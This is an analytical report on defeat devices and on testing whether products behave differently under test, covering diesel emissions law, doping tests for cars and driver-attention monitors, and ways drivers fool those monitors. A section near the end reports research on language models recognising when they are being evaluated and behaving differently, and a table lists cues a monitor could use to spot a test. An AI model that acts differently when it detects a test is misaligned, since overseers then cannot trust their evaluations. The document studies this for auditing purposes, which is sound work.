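*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) presents the EU definition of a defeat device alongside the American one. The EU definition covers both the sensing and the loss of effectiveness in one sentence. EU Regulation 715/2007 bans defeat devices, with exceptions for engine protection, engine starting and conditions that the tests substantially include.

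Neither definition requires the software to recognise a test or the maker to intend a deception. Fiat's timer could therefore qualify even if nobody could prove why it was there.

The exception for engine protection could easily have made the ban ineffective, since almost any emission control adds some wear. Many makers reduced exhaust recirculation in cold or hot weather and said that this protected the engine. In December 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that preventing wear or the build-up of dirt was not enough to qualify for the exception, and that the device must protect against sudden damage that creates a danger while someone is driving.

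In July 2022, the Court considered Volkswagen software that fully controlled emissions only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. It ruled that a device that had to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions could not qualify for an exemption, even if it protected the engine. The maker also had to show that no other technical solution had been available when the car was approved.

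This reading is sensible. Volkswagen's exhaust parts may have failed because cars stayed in test mode for too long, but that suggests the cars could not durably meet the standard, which is a poor reason to exempt them. In August 2025, the Court added that a maker does not escape liability for an unlawful device merely because a national authority approved it. No similar body of law defines when and for what reasons a maker may weaken an attention monitor.

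### Why intent is harder to prove

An auditor can show a difference in a car's behaviour by measuring the same car twice. Showing intent also requires evidence of what people knew and wanted, because the difference can come from a programming error, a legitimate protective measure or a test that covers too few conditions.

The software's design can provide clues to its purpose. Curves that closely follow an official test have no obvious use except to detect that test. A timer is more ambiguous, and a temperature limit is even more so, because engines behave differently in the cold. The label "homologation" in Fiat's software is suggestive, but it does not show who decided to use the function or what they believed about the law.

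In Volkswagen's case, US prosecutors obtained much more direct evidence. In May 2006, an engineer emailed colleagues to warn that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not be used as it stood for the American project. That November, after a briefing on the software, a supervisor told staff to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked.

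An outside auditor would not normally see any of this. Some of it no longer exists, because employees deleted files in 2015 as the company prepared to confess. Establishing individual guilt takes a long time even with a prosecutor's powers. A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025, almost ten years after the EPA's notice, and the judgment was open to appeal.

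Disclosure rules can make cheating easier to punish even when they don't prevent it. Volkswagen had to list its auxiliary devices when it applied for approval, and it left out the defeat device. CARB could then argue that cars with an undeclared defeat device had no valid approval, without having to prove intent. A similar rule for driver monitors would require makers to list every condition that relaxes the alerts. Any unlisted condition that an auditor found would then be a violation in itself.

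### What regulators changed, and whether it worked

On 25 September 2015, a week after the notice of violation, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. CARB told all carmakers that it would begin using enhanced test procedures for modern diesels. These tests are meant to depart from the official profile in ways that carmakers cannot prepare for. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) gives a formal account of how closely a car's emissions in such a test should match its official result.

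The new tests produced a result within six weeks. Volkswagen had admitted to cheating only with its 2.0-litre engines. In March 2015 CARB had approved the company's 2016 3.0-litre models after Audi employees falsely assured the regulator that these did not have the same problem. CARB's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW) 2016 Test Group* (2015), a letter dated 2 November, reported tests of an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg on non-standard profiles. Both behaved like the cars with known defeat devices. The EPA and Environment Canada had found similar evidence in another Touareg and a Porsche Cayenne.

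Volkswagen denied it the same day. On 19 November, Audi representatives admitted to three undeclared auxiliary devices and conceded that one met the US definition of a defeat device. The company also told the EPA that this device had been in all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009.

This is good evidence that varied tests can find what a maker hides behind its assurances. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a maker nobody suspected, because CARB was particularly interested in these engines after the first admission. The letter also gives no figure for how many cars without cheating software the screening would flag.

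Regulators also tested Volkswagen's repairs. The EPA and CARB approved most of the listed modifications in 2017 and 2018, but rejected one for Passats with manual gearboxes.

Europe had begun preparing to test cars on the road before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the West Virginia data with European measurements, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips in all. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the working group that was adding road tests to EU type approval. Road tests became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, but the EU later reduced this allowance.

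A road test is harder to recognise than a fixed speed profile because traffic and hills make every trip different. But the rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style, so software could behave differently outside those limits. The EU therefore added other safeguards. Makers must give approval authorities a confidential description of their auxiliary emission strategies, and since 2020 national authorities have had to check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine makers.

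It is harder to tell whether these measures have ended deception. Lower emissions on the road are the main goal, and road tests give manufacturers a direct reason to achieve them. But lower road emissions would not prove that cars had stopped distinguishing tests from ordinary driving, since a car could meet the road limit and still run cleaner when its software recognised a test. Detecting this requires comparing the same car under both conditions. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* summarises a seven-step method for doing so using only vehicle tests, without access to the code. The researchers demonstrated it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

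Euro 7, the EU's next set of emission standards, also addresses tampering by owners and garages. Makers will have to design cars so that the emission controls, odometer and emissions-monitoring software are hard to tamper with. The rules apply to new types of car from late November 2026, so there are no results yet.

The principle would suit attention monitoring well because it makes the maker responsible for making the system hard for users to fool. The foreseeable-misuse clause in UN Regulation 171 is close to this principle. Neither rule will have much effect unless someone other than the maker tries the attacks.

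### Where the analogy stops

Two laboratories can measure NOx in the same exhaust, compare their instruments and check the result, in grams per kilometre, against a legal limit, but attention has no agreed physical measure. An auditor can time how long a driver monitor takes to give an alert, and European rules limit that time. To compare results from the test and the road, though, the auditor has to assume that the driver was equally inattentive in both. If the monitor reacts later on the road, its maker can reply that the driver was glancing ahead or sitting differently.

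The differences may also be much smaller. Car A emitted at least 15 times the limit on every route, which ordinary variation could not explain. The Hyundai in AAA's tests was far less consistent from run to run, though nothing suggested that it recognised the test. With that much variation, an auditor would need many runs to show that a monitor was, say, 30% slower outside a test.

Road testing is also safer for emissions than for attention monitors. The West Virginia researchers could drive normally while the equipment recorded the exhaust, but testing an attention monitor on the road requires somebody to behave inattentively in traffic.

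Diesel buyers were victims of the fraud. Volkswagen had marketed the cars to them as "clean diesel", and they had no reason to want a car that secretly broke the law. By contrast, a driver who finds alerts irritating may welcome a monitor that becomes more lenient after approval, and has little reason to report it. The owners who sued Hyundai in 2026 complained of too many warnings. Passengers and other road users have the most reason to object to too few warnings, but they cannot see how the monitor behaves.

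After a crash under partial automation, a maker accused of weakening its monitor could also point out that the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Volkswagen had no such defence, because nobody could blame diesel owners for their cars' emissions.

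## Testing for behaviour that changes under test

CARB exposed Volkswagen's larger engines by testing them on driving profiles the company had not prepared for. But any car's emissions vary a little when the driving changes, so a tester needs a rule for how much change is suspicious. Computer scientists have written one, called robust cleanness. They call software "doped" if its maker has hidden functions in it that work against users or society, and they call a test that applies the rule a doping test. The tester departs slightly from the official test and checks whether the product's behaviour changes more than it should, which can be done without access to the code.

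### The rule

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned an earlier definition of robust cleanness into a procedure for testing real products. It uses these terms:

- i is a standard input, meaning what the official test feeds the product. For a car on rollers, this is its speed at each second.
- i′ is the input in the modified test.
- o and o′ are the outputs that follow from i and i′, such as NOx per kilometre.
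- d_in and d_out measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs. For the car, these are plain differences in km/h and mg/km.
- κᵢ is the largest input distance at which the comparison still counts.
- κₒ is the largest output distance that is acceptable.

In its simplest form, the rule is:

> If d_in(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then d_out(o, o′) ≤ κₒ.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) picture the two limits as tubes, one around the standard input and one around the standard output. As long as the modified input stays inside its tube, the output has to stay inside the other. For a test that lasts some time, the condition applies moment by moment:

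> At every moment k: if d_in(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κᵢ for every moment j up to k, then d_out(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κₒ.

Here i[j] is the input at moment j. If the driver strays outside the tube after twelve minutes, the rule no longer applies from then on, even if the speed later returns to the tube. Anything suspicious in the first twelve minutes still counts.

Many products also behave slightly differently each time, so the full definition compares sets of outputs. Every output in the modified test must be within κₒ of an output that the standard test can produce, which rules out added behaviour. Every output in the standard test must also be within κₒ of one that the modified test can produce, which rules out dropped behaviour.

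Fixed limits are crude because they allow the same change in output for a tiny change in input as for a large one. A variant called func-cleanness replaces them with a function f and requires d_out ≤ f(d_in), so the allowed change in output can grow with the change in input.

A driver who starts accelerating two seconds late may briefly be 20 km/h away from the profile, although the trip is essentially the same. Under the simple rule, this run is dismissed and so counts as a pass. In *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020), Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues therefore add a time tolerance, τ. Two runs are close if each moment in one can be matched to a moment in the other, at most τ seconds earlier or later, at which the speeds differ by no more than κᵢ. A stricter version also requires events to happen in the same order.

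### A Nissan on the rollers

Both groups tested a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine. The car's NOx limit is 80 mg/km, and its papers list 60.8 mg/km. Its official test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasts 1,180 seconds and repeats an urban pattern four times before a faster extra-urban part. The researchers set κᵢ at 15 km/h and κₒ at 180 mg/km.

| Series | Cycle | Change from the official test | NOx (mg/km) |
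|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | NEDC | None | 180 |
| 2019 paper | PowerNEDC | Harder acceleration in one phase of each urban pattern | 204 |
| 2019 paper | SineNEDC | Speed swings by up to 5 km/h throughout | 584 |
| November 2020 | NEDC | None | 182 (average of two runs) |
| November 2020 | PermNEDC | Urban phases in a different order | 392 and 316 |
| November 2020 | DoubleNEDC | Two cycles in a row | 229 then 382; 207 then 408 |
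| November 2020 | SineNEDC | As above | 483 and 632 |

In the earlier series, PowerNEDC passed, with a rise of 24 mg/km, and SineNEDC failed, with a rise of 404.

The results of the later series depended heavily on the timing rule. Without a time tolerance, the second DoubleNEDC run and the first SineNEDC run did not count, because the driver had strayed from the profile by up to 25 and 18 km/h respectively. With a tolerance of two seconds, both counted and failed. The first PermNEDC run failed if the researchers accepted any reordering of the official speeds. If they accepted only the order they had planned, the driver was 1 km/h too far off, and the run counted only with a tolerance of three seconds. In the end, five of the six modified runs failed. The second PermNEDC run passed, with emissions up by 134 mg/km.

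### Ruling out physics

A large rise in emissions is suspicious only if the engine's physics cannot account for it. The SineNEDC results are the weakest evidence by this standard, because constantly speeding up and slowing down can increase NOx even in a car without a defeat device. Biewer and colleagues accept this but consider increases by factors of 2.7 and 3.5 too high for a trustworthy system. The 2019 measurements partly support this view, because the car emitted slightly less carbon dioxide per kilometre on the SineNEDC than on the official cycle, so it was not burning more fuel.

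The PermNEDC result is more informative. Emissions hardly changed during the reordered urban part but rose in the extra-urban part that followed, which the researchers had left unchanged.

DoubleNEDC is the best of the three designs because the second cycle should have been cleaner than the first, yet emissions nearly doubled. Many emission controls need a hot engine to work properly, and none needs a cold one. A timer that runs out after 1,180 seconds would produce this result. One of the car's internal cleaning phases, which start at times an outsider cannot predict, could spoil a single run, but is less likely to have spoiled the second cycle of both runs.

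The researchers call the results clear indications of software doping. That seems fair for DoubleNEDC, but they tested one car, which was three years old in the later series, and drove each cycle only twice in that series. The two SineNEDC runs differed by 149 mg/km, which is not far below κₒ. The car also emitted about three times its certified value on the official cycle. The 2019 paper suggests that missing calibration and the absence of a maker's usual preparations explain the gap, but the figure barely changed when the later series added the official warm-up drive and temperature control.

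### Choosing the next test by computer

There are endless possible modified cycles, and each takes hours to prepare and drive, so Biewer and colleagues used a computer search to choose among them. They recorded speed, acceleration and NOx on ordinary road trips in two Audi A6 diesels. They then predicted the NOx at each moment of a new cycle by averaging the values recorded at similar speeds and accelerations. Using these predictions, an algorithm searched up to 3,000 cycles for the one most likely to break the rule.

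For the 2020 car, they predicted 86 mg/km on the NEDC and 182 on a nearby cycle, a difference of 96, which is more than the κₒ of 88. For the 2021 car, they predicted 9 mg/km on the NEDC and only 11 on the worst cycle they found. They had not yet driven either cycle on rollers, so these figures are forecasts.

A forecast based only on speed and acceleration cannot account for a timer, a steering-wheel check or anything else that depends on the rest of the trip. It can help a tester find driving that an engine handles badly, but it would usually miss the kind of switch that Volkswagen used. A forecast for driver monitors would need a much fuller record, including the time since the last restart.

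### The same test for a driver monitor

In the official test of the invented Alder, the driver looks down and the first alert comes after 8 seconds. An auditor repeats the test on a similar road nearby, in a different jacket, with a prop of a different colour, under slightly thicker cloud and with the steps in a different order. The alert takes 24 seconds. If κₒ is 3 seconds, the rule allows at most 11 seconds, so this alert comes 13 seconds too late. At 30 metres per second, the Alder travels 480 metres further before the alert than it did in the official test.

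Measuring the output is easy, but the input is harder because jackets and clouds have no common unit. One solution is to give each feature its own limit and look at the feature that comes closest to breaking it:

> d_in(i, i′) = the largest value of (change in a feature ÷ limit for that feature)

With κᵢ set to 1, a variant counts as close only if every feature stays within its limit. Light and speed have numerical limits. Features such as clothing can have a list of permitted options, where the distance between any two options on the list is zero and the distance to anything else is infinite.

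The auditor also has to rule out chance. Suppose the Alder's alert comes after 7, 8 or 9 seconds in repeated official runs. If it takes 24 seconds outside the official test, the Alder fails, because no official delay is within 3 seconds of that. But an erratic monitor with official delays ranging from 5 to 25 seconds would pass, because 24 seconds is close to one of its official delays. The Hyundai in AAA's tests was erratic in this way. A doping test therefore needs to be combined with an absolute time limit.

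Doing the official and modified runs in random order on the same day helps keep changes in the weather or the tester from being mistaken for an effect of the set-up. If the set-up made no difference, the probability that all five modified delays would be longer than all five official ones is 1 in 252. With three runs of each, the probability is 1 in 20, so the same pattern would be too weak to support an accusation.

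What plays the part of physics here is how well the camera can see the driver. Thicker cloud or a bulky collar might make the face harder to read, and an honest monitor would slow down. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can vary the difficulty and the resemblance to the official test independently. Invented results might look like this:

| | Resembles the official test | Does not resemble it |
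|---|---|---|
| Face easy to see | 8 s | 24 s |
| Face harder to see | 10 s | 25 s |

Harder conditions delay the alert by a second or two, while departing from the official test routine delays it by about 15 seconds. The most convincing test variants follow the example of the DoubleNEDC and make the driver easier to monitor. If the alert comes later despite better light and a clearer view of the eyes, the manufacturer will struggle to blame the camera.

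### Who sets the distances

The result depends on κᵢ and κₒ, so whoever sets them largely decides which cars fail. Biewer and colleagues imagine that makers might publish their own limits so that buyers can compare cars, or that legal authorities might set them. Letting makers choose works when a maker wants to advertise its limits, but one with something to hide would choose a very small κᵢ and a large κₒ.

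For driver monitors, an approval authority should set both limits before the tests begin. It could base κₒ on how much alert delays vary when a laboratory repeats the official test, and ask camera specialists which changes in light or clothing an honest system should tolerate. If no authority has set the limits, an outside tester can choose ones that favour the maker, as the researchers did with the Nissan. Their κₒ of 180 mg/km allowed the car's emissions almost to double, which makes a failure hard to dismiss.

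### What a doping test misses

A pass proves much less than a failure. A tester sees one run at a time, while the definition covers everything the product could do, so Biewer and colleagues show that even a product that passes every test their procedure can generate might not be robustly clean. There are also weaknesses that matter for monitors in particular:

- The rule says nothing about conditions far from the test. If the official test takes place by day and κᵢ excludes darkness, a monitor could be lenient every night and still pass.
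- A maker can stay just inside the limit. An Alder that gave its alert after 8 seconds in the test and 11 everywhere else would be clean by this definition.
- A monitor that is equally bad everywhere passes. The resetting timer in the San Antonio crash would behave the same way in the official test and the variant.

A failure shows that the monitor depends too heavily on some detail of the official test, but not that anyone intended this. The next step is to identify that detail.

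### How a monitor could recognise a published test

Published test procedures contain many details that rarely occur together in ordinary driving. The details below come from the IIHS and EU procedures, and many modern cars have the sensors to detect them. The procedures contain no evidence that any maker uses these details to recognise a test.

| Cue | What could register it | How a tester could remove it |
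|---|---|---|
| Locking, unlocking and restarting before each run | Door and ignition signals | Drive for an hour before some runs |
| A steady speed on a flat, straight road without traffic | Speed sensors, map, forward camera | Use ordinary roads, with a safety driver |
| The location of a known test track | Satellite navigation | Change tracks |
| A covered lens shortly before a long look down | Cabin camera | Shuffle the order of the tests |
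| A passenger in every gaze test | Seat switch | Carry passengers on ordinary drives too |
| Regular pauses between looks at fixed points | Gaze software | Vary the pauses |
| Wheels reporting speed while the car stands still | Motion sensors and satellite navigation | Test on a moving car |

The last cue is the most worrying. It can arise when a laboratory simulates the car's speed in a test under the EU distraction rule. Unless the laboratory also simulates the motion sensor readings and the satellite signal, the car receives a combination of readings that almost never occurs on a road. The unturned steering wheel in the Volkswagen case was a similar cue. Testing at least a few points on a moving car would be an inexpensive precaution.

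A switch that requires all of the cues turns off when any one is removed, but a switch that responds to any single cue turns off only when all of them are removed. For five cues, a tester can cover both cases with seven set-ups: the official test, five versions that each lack a different cue, and one with no cues. More complicated combinations would need more runs.

### A switch, a tuned product or a hidden setting

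When a monitor does worse away from the official test, there are several possible causes, and they differ in how blameworthy they are.

A coded switch is a rule that an engineer wrote to detect the test and change the monitor's behaviour. It tends to make the monitor's delay jump, from about 8 seconds while all the test cues are present to 24 as soon as one disappears. This would be a defeat device in the sense that the diesel cases established.

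Tuning means adjusting a monitor to do well on the published test, without making it detect that it is being tested. Engineers run the published routine, find that the monitor misses a look at the centre of the steering wheel, and adjust it until it detects that look. The monitor may be no better at detecting a look at the passenger's footwell, which the protocol doesn't include. Its performance then usually declines gradually as the test becomes less like the published routine. Tuning is legal and partly desirable, since a rating is meant to make manufacturers fix what it measures. It misleads buyers when the monitor improves only on what the protocol covers.

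Hidden and regional settings are stored values that make the same software stricter in some cars than in others. A maker may have a lawful reason for this, because rules differ between countries. The setting becomes deceptive if the maker uses a result from a strict market to sell cars in a lenient one, or supplies test cars with a setting that customers do not get. A doping test on one car cannot reveal this, however many variants it includes, so the auditor has to compare different cars.

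A Tesla case from 2023 concerns a setting of this kind, which was said to suppress the prompts that tell drivers to hold the wheel. Krisher reported that NHTSA ordered Tesla to provide information about it. The order is not a finding that Tesla broke the law, and it does not by itself establish how many cars had the setting, who could switch it on or why the company created it.

The setting reportedly did not depend on whether anyone was testing the car, so whether it resembled a defeat device depends on who had it. It would weaken the monitor in normal use if it were in customers' cars, but not if it were confined to the company's own development cars. A test with the setting off is weak evidence about a car that has it on.

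The NTSB's findings on the Ford crashes, the IIHS ratings and AAA's road tests do not identify a proven defeat device in any driver monitor. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of this work was designed to compare how a monitor behaves in an official test with how it behaves outside one.

### Recognition that nobody programmed

Software that learns from examples could learn to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. The best evidence that this can happen comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers test these models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour before release, and the models can often detect that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

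A year later, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where it came from. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

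The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

This measures an ability, and Li and colleagues stress that they did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. In other experiments they cite, researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

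None of this transfers directly to a gaze classifier. A language model's training text includes a great deal about how people test AI, and the model can reason in words about whether a conversation is artificial. A gaze classifier receives an image of a face and returns two angles. Developers train it to match labelled examples of gaze. This training includes no information about what a test is and does not reward the classifier for behaving differently during one.

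The network can still learn to do better under test without detecting the test. If a maker adds thousands of images from rehearsals of the official test to the training data, the network may become unusually accurate for those testers, that track and that light. It would then do better under test, as a tuned product does, and a doping test could reveal the difference. The risk would be greater if a maker trained the whole alert system to score well on the protocol while annoying drivers as little as possible, because the system could do better on both goals by telling tests apart from ordinary driving.

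The methods of the language-model research are more useful to an auditor than its results. Li and colleagues also use their benchmark to measure how recognisable each test is. An auditor could do the same by recording a car's sensor signals in official tests and on ordinary drives, then training a simple program to tell them apart. If the program succeeds almost every time, a monitor could too, and the auditor needs to make the test more like an ordinary drive.

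The study's records of real use came from several language models, and the model that produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. An auditor who used one driver for every official run and another for every road drive would have the same problem, because the program might learn to recognise the driver.

### Comparing the countermeasures

| Countermeasure | What it can expose | What it misses | What it requires |
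|---|---|---|---|
| Secret variants | Switches and tuning tied to the published routine | Settings that differ between cars | New variants in every round |
| Cars bought anonymously | Specially prepared test cars | Switches present in every car | Money, and time to drive normally first |
| Checking that the tested software is the sold software | Different code or settings in customers' cars | Switches present in both | A trusted way to read the software |
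| Access to the code | Rules written for the test, including dormant ones | Most learned recognition | Cooperation or legal powers |
| Logs | Differences between tests and daily use | Inattention that the monitor never registered | Records that the maker cannot alter |

Secret variants are the best value because they work whether the cause is a switch or tuning, and the auditor needs nothing from the maker. The drawback is fairness, since a maker cannot prepare for a test it has not seen and may object that the variant was harder. Publishing each variant after use partly answers this objection, as does fixing κᵢ in advance so that everyone knows how far a variant may go.

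Buying cars anonymously prevents a maker from choosing which car the auditor gets. But a connected car may send its location and the driver's behaviour back to the maker, so a week on a test track with the camera lenses covered could reveal that the car is being tested. The auditor should register the car to a private person and use it for ordinary trips before and between tests.

An auditor can check that the tested software is the software sold by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one character of a file changes. A version number is not enough. The hash must cover the stored settings as well as the code, because Volkswagen's defeat device depended on both. The auditor should also calculate the hash independently, since a car programmed to cheat could report the expected one. The check would not cover settings that the maker sends over the internet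 during a drive.

Access to the code gives the clearest answer when engineers wrote the switch by hand, as with the test curves in Volkswagen's engine software. A neural network contains millions of numbers rather than readable curves, and tools such as SecureGaze look for a particular kind of hidden trigger. Makers also have a legitimate interest in keeping their code private. An authority could reasonably wait to demand access until a car fails a doping test and there is a specific difference to explain.

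Logs can show which settings were active and how long each alert took, both during the test and afterwards. Because the maker often controls the logs, an authority could require the car to record every change to the monitor's settings, with its time and source. With such a record, an authority would have been able to answer several of the questions about the Tesla setting.

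## Checking monitors on public roads after sale

A doping test can show that a monitor behaves the same way in an official test and in close variants of it, but driving on public roads is far more varied than any set of variants. Once on sale, a monitor has to cope with thousands of faces, low sun, rain and winding roads. Drivers use it for long enough to learn its timing, sellers develop products to fool it, and the maker can replace its software overnight. An auditor cannot add all this to a track test, partly because next year's circumvention products do not exist yet, so someone has to keep checking the cars that people drive.

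### A month with a Volvo

The best evidence on how drivers' behavior changes comes from two trials that IIHS ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first, reported in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), studied 29 drivers in the Boston area. Each driver had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and was told to use it like their own car. Its partial automation, Pilot Assist, used a torque sensor to check for hands on the wheel.

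The researchers filmed the drivers and measured the share of motorway driving time they spent on distracting activities such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project without a request from the researchers, who therefore split the drivers into three groups for analysis. Group A drove before both updates. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering active in more places. Group C drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel alerts more insistent.

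| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second fortnight | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted when driving by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first fortnight and the second. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

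Group B's results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a steering sensor. These drivers kept a hand on the wheel for nearly all of their time with Pilot Assist, as Volvo intended, but in the second two weeks they spent a quarter of that time doing something else, which the torque sensor could not detect.

However, the rise in groups A and B is based on very little driving. The ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total in the second fortnight, so 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. Under the statistical model, group B's odds of distraction rose by a factor of between 1.2 and 15.8. The increase for group A was not statistically significant.

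Only group C was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it throughout the month. Weighting the distraction percentages by hours driven gives monthly figures of about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% by hand for group A, and about 11% and 12% for group B. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist, which is true of the second fortnight but not of the whole month.

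Nobody can tell how much the software updates contributed, because group C also did more motorway driving and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest that heavy use on roads where the system works well may explain why group C was distracted so early. To isolate the effect of an update, researchers would need to assign drivers at random to the old or new software and study both groups at the same time.

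An earlier paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), also found that drivers became less engaged over the month. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan said drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. But the 2021 paper analysed an earlier version of group A's data, so it isn't separate confirmation.

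### Learning when the alerts come

The second trial, reported in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), examined how drivers respond to alerts. The researchers lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles.

Autopilot monitored these drivers only through steering torque. Its first alert was silent, with an icon, a flashing light and a message asking for a slight turn of the wheel. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

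| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers had learned how long they could wait before the alerts became unpleasant. In the seconds around the first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share of time spent looking off the road rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

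A maker that judged its monitor only by escalations would have seen a 64% improvement in a month when drivers were paying less attention around the alerts. The fall in escalations is still a benefit, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. Mueller and colleagues conclude that firm alerts and lockouts change behaviour, and the numbers support this. But drivers learn to do exactly what ends the alert, so the car should require something closer to watching the road than a nudge of the wheel.

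Also, in about half of the first-stage alerts that analysts could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers who often get such alerts have good reason to treat them as a nuisance.

The trial has limits. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Analysts coded behaviour only during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after each one, so the trial did not measure how attentive drivers were over whole trips. The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

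### Where adaptation ends and circumvention begins

Most of these drivers responded to the alert as required, although in 126 cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. This is adaptation, in which the driver learns which response the maker accepts and gives it, often while doing something else. Circumvention includes covering the camera or showing it an artificial face.

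A driver who nudges the wheel only to prevent an alert blurs the line between normal use and fooling the monitor. AAA's researchers did something similar on purpose when they tried to prevent alerts with steering inputs and brief glances. In a log of steering torque, their inputs could look the same as those of a volunteer who nudged the wheel out of habit. An auditor needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as video, an object found in the car or the driver's own account.

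The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Liveness detection would not help with group B, whose faces and hands were real. To counter adaptation, Mueller and colleagues suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating them faster and taking into account how often a driver has already triggered them, though they acknowledge that these ideas need testing. A monitor that becomes stricter with each alert would be harder to exploit, but drivers who get false alerts would also face stricter monitoring.

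### Model heads in China

In October 2025, a software update switched on monitoring for distracted drivers in Tesla's cars in China. Drivers who look away for more than a few seconds get a warning, and those who ignore it can lose the assistance features for a week, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Tesla's driver-monitoring system are treating miniature plastic doll heads as real humans*.

Some drivers responded by covering the camera. Tesla then warned owners that the features would stop working if something obstructed the camera's view. This blocked the simplest attack but gave drivers a reason to show the camera a fake face. Some began using miniature heads modelled on celebrities, while others used photographs, images that seem to move, or small screens playing a video of a face.

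*Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads* (New Mobility News, 2026) describes a small but rapidly growing trade and credits Wired with breaking the story in June 2026. Most of the other coverage retells Wired's account. NDTV repeats one Model 3 owner's claim that a model head let him go up to 30 minutes without an alert on a long trip. A seller of the video screens claimed an error rate of zero.

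These claims make it plausible that the attacks worked on some cars with some software. They do not establish a success rate, because people post the videos in which a trick works and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test, and Tesla does not appear to have responded publicly to the reports. A laboratory could find out how often the attacks work fairly cheaply by buying the products, recording the software version and running enough trials of each on a closed road.

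Sales and videos also do not show how many drivers use these products. Some buyers may never put the head in a car, or may give up when it fails, while others may use it on every trip. Sales figures also leave out drivers who tape up a photograph instead. Estimating the rate of use would require a sample of ordinary drivers, including those who have never posted a video.

A car could pass IIHS's tests for a covered camera and an obscured face and still be fooled by a model head, which is an obvious thing for drivers to try once they find that covering the camera no longer works.

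### Acting against sellers

Regulators can also try to stop the sale of devices that fool the monitors. NHTSA's 2018 order against the Autopilot Buddy had a clear target, because one company sold the branded product and advertised that it reduced alerts. The model heads are much harder to deal with. Electrek (2026) reports that sellers market them as "travel companions" and "dashboard decorations", so a regulator would have to prove that they are meant to fool a monitor. One seller of the video screens claims to have customers in the United States, Canada and Korea, so no single national authority could stop all its sales.

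Banning one listing for a circumvention product may just send buyers to another, whereas a better monitor counters every seller's product at once. Regulators could buy new circumvention products as they appear and pass them to the laboratories that test cars, which would also give auditors an up-to-date set of attacks.

### A recall of two million cars

A US regulator that finds a monitor too weak can press for a recall. In 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation that focused on 322 crashes involving Autopilot, according to AgriNews (2023). It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that, after discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for every model it had equipped with Autopilot.

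The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. AgriNews reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, though it agreed to update the software. But NHTSA describes its findings as consistent with Tesla's recall filing.

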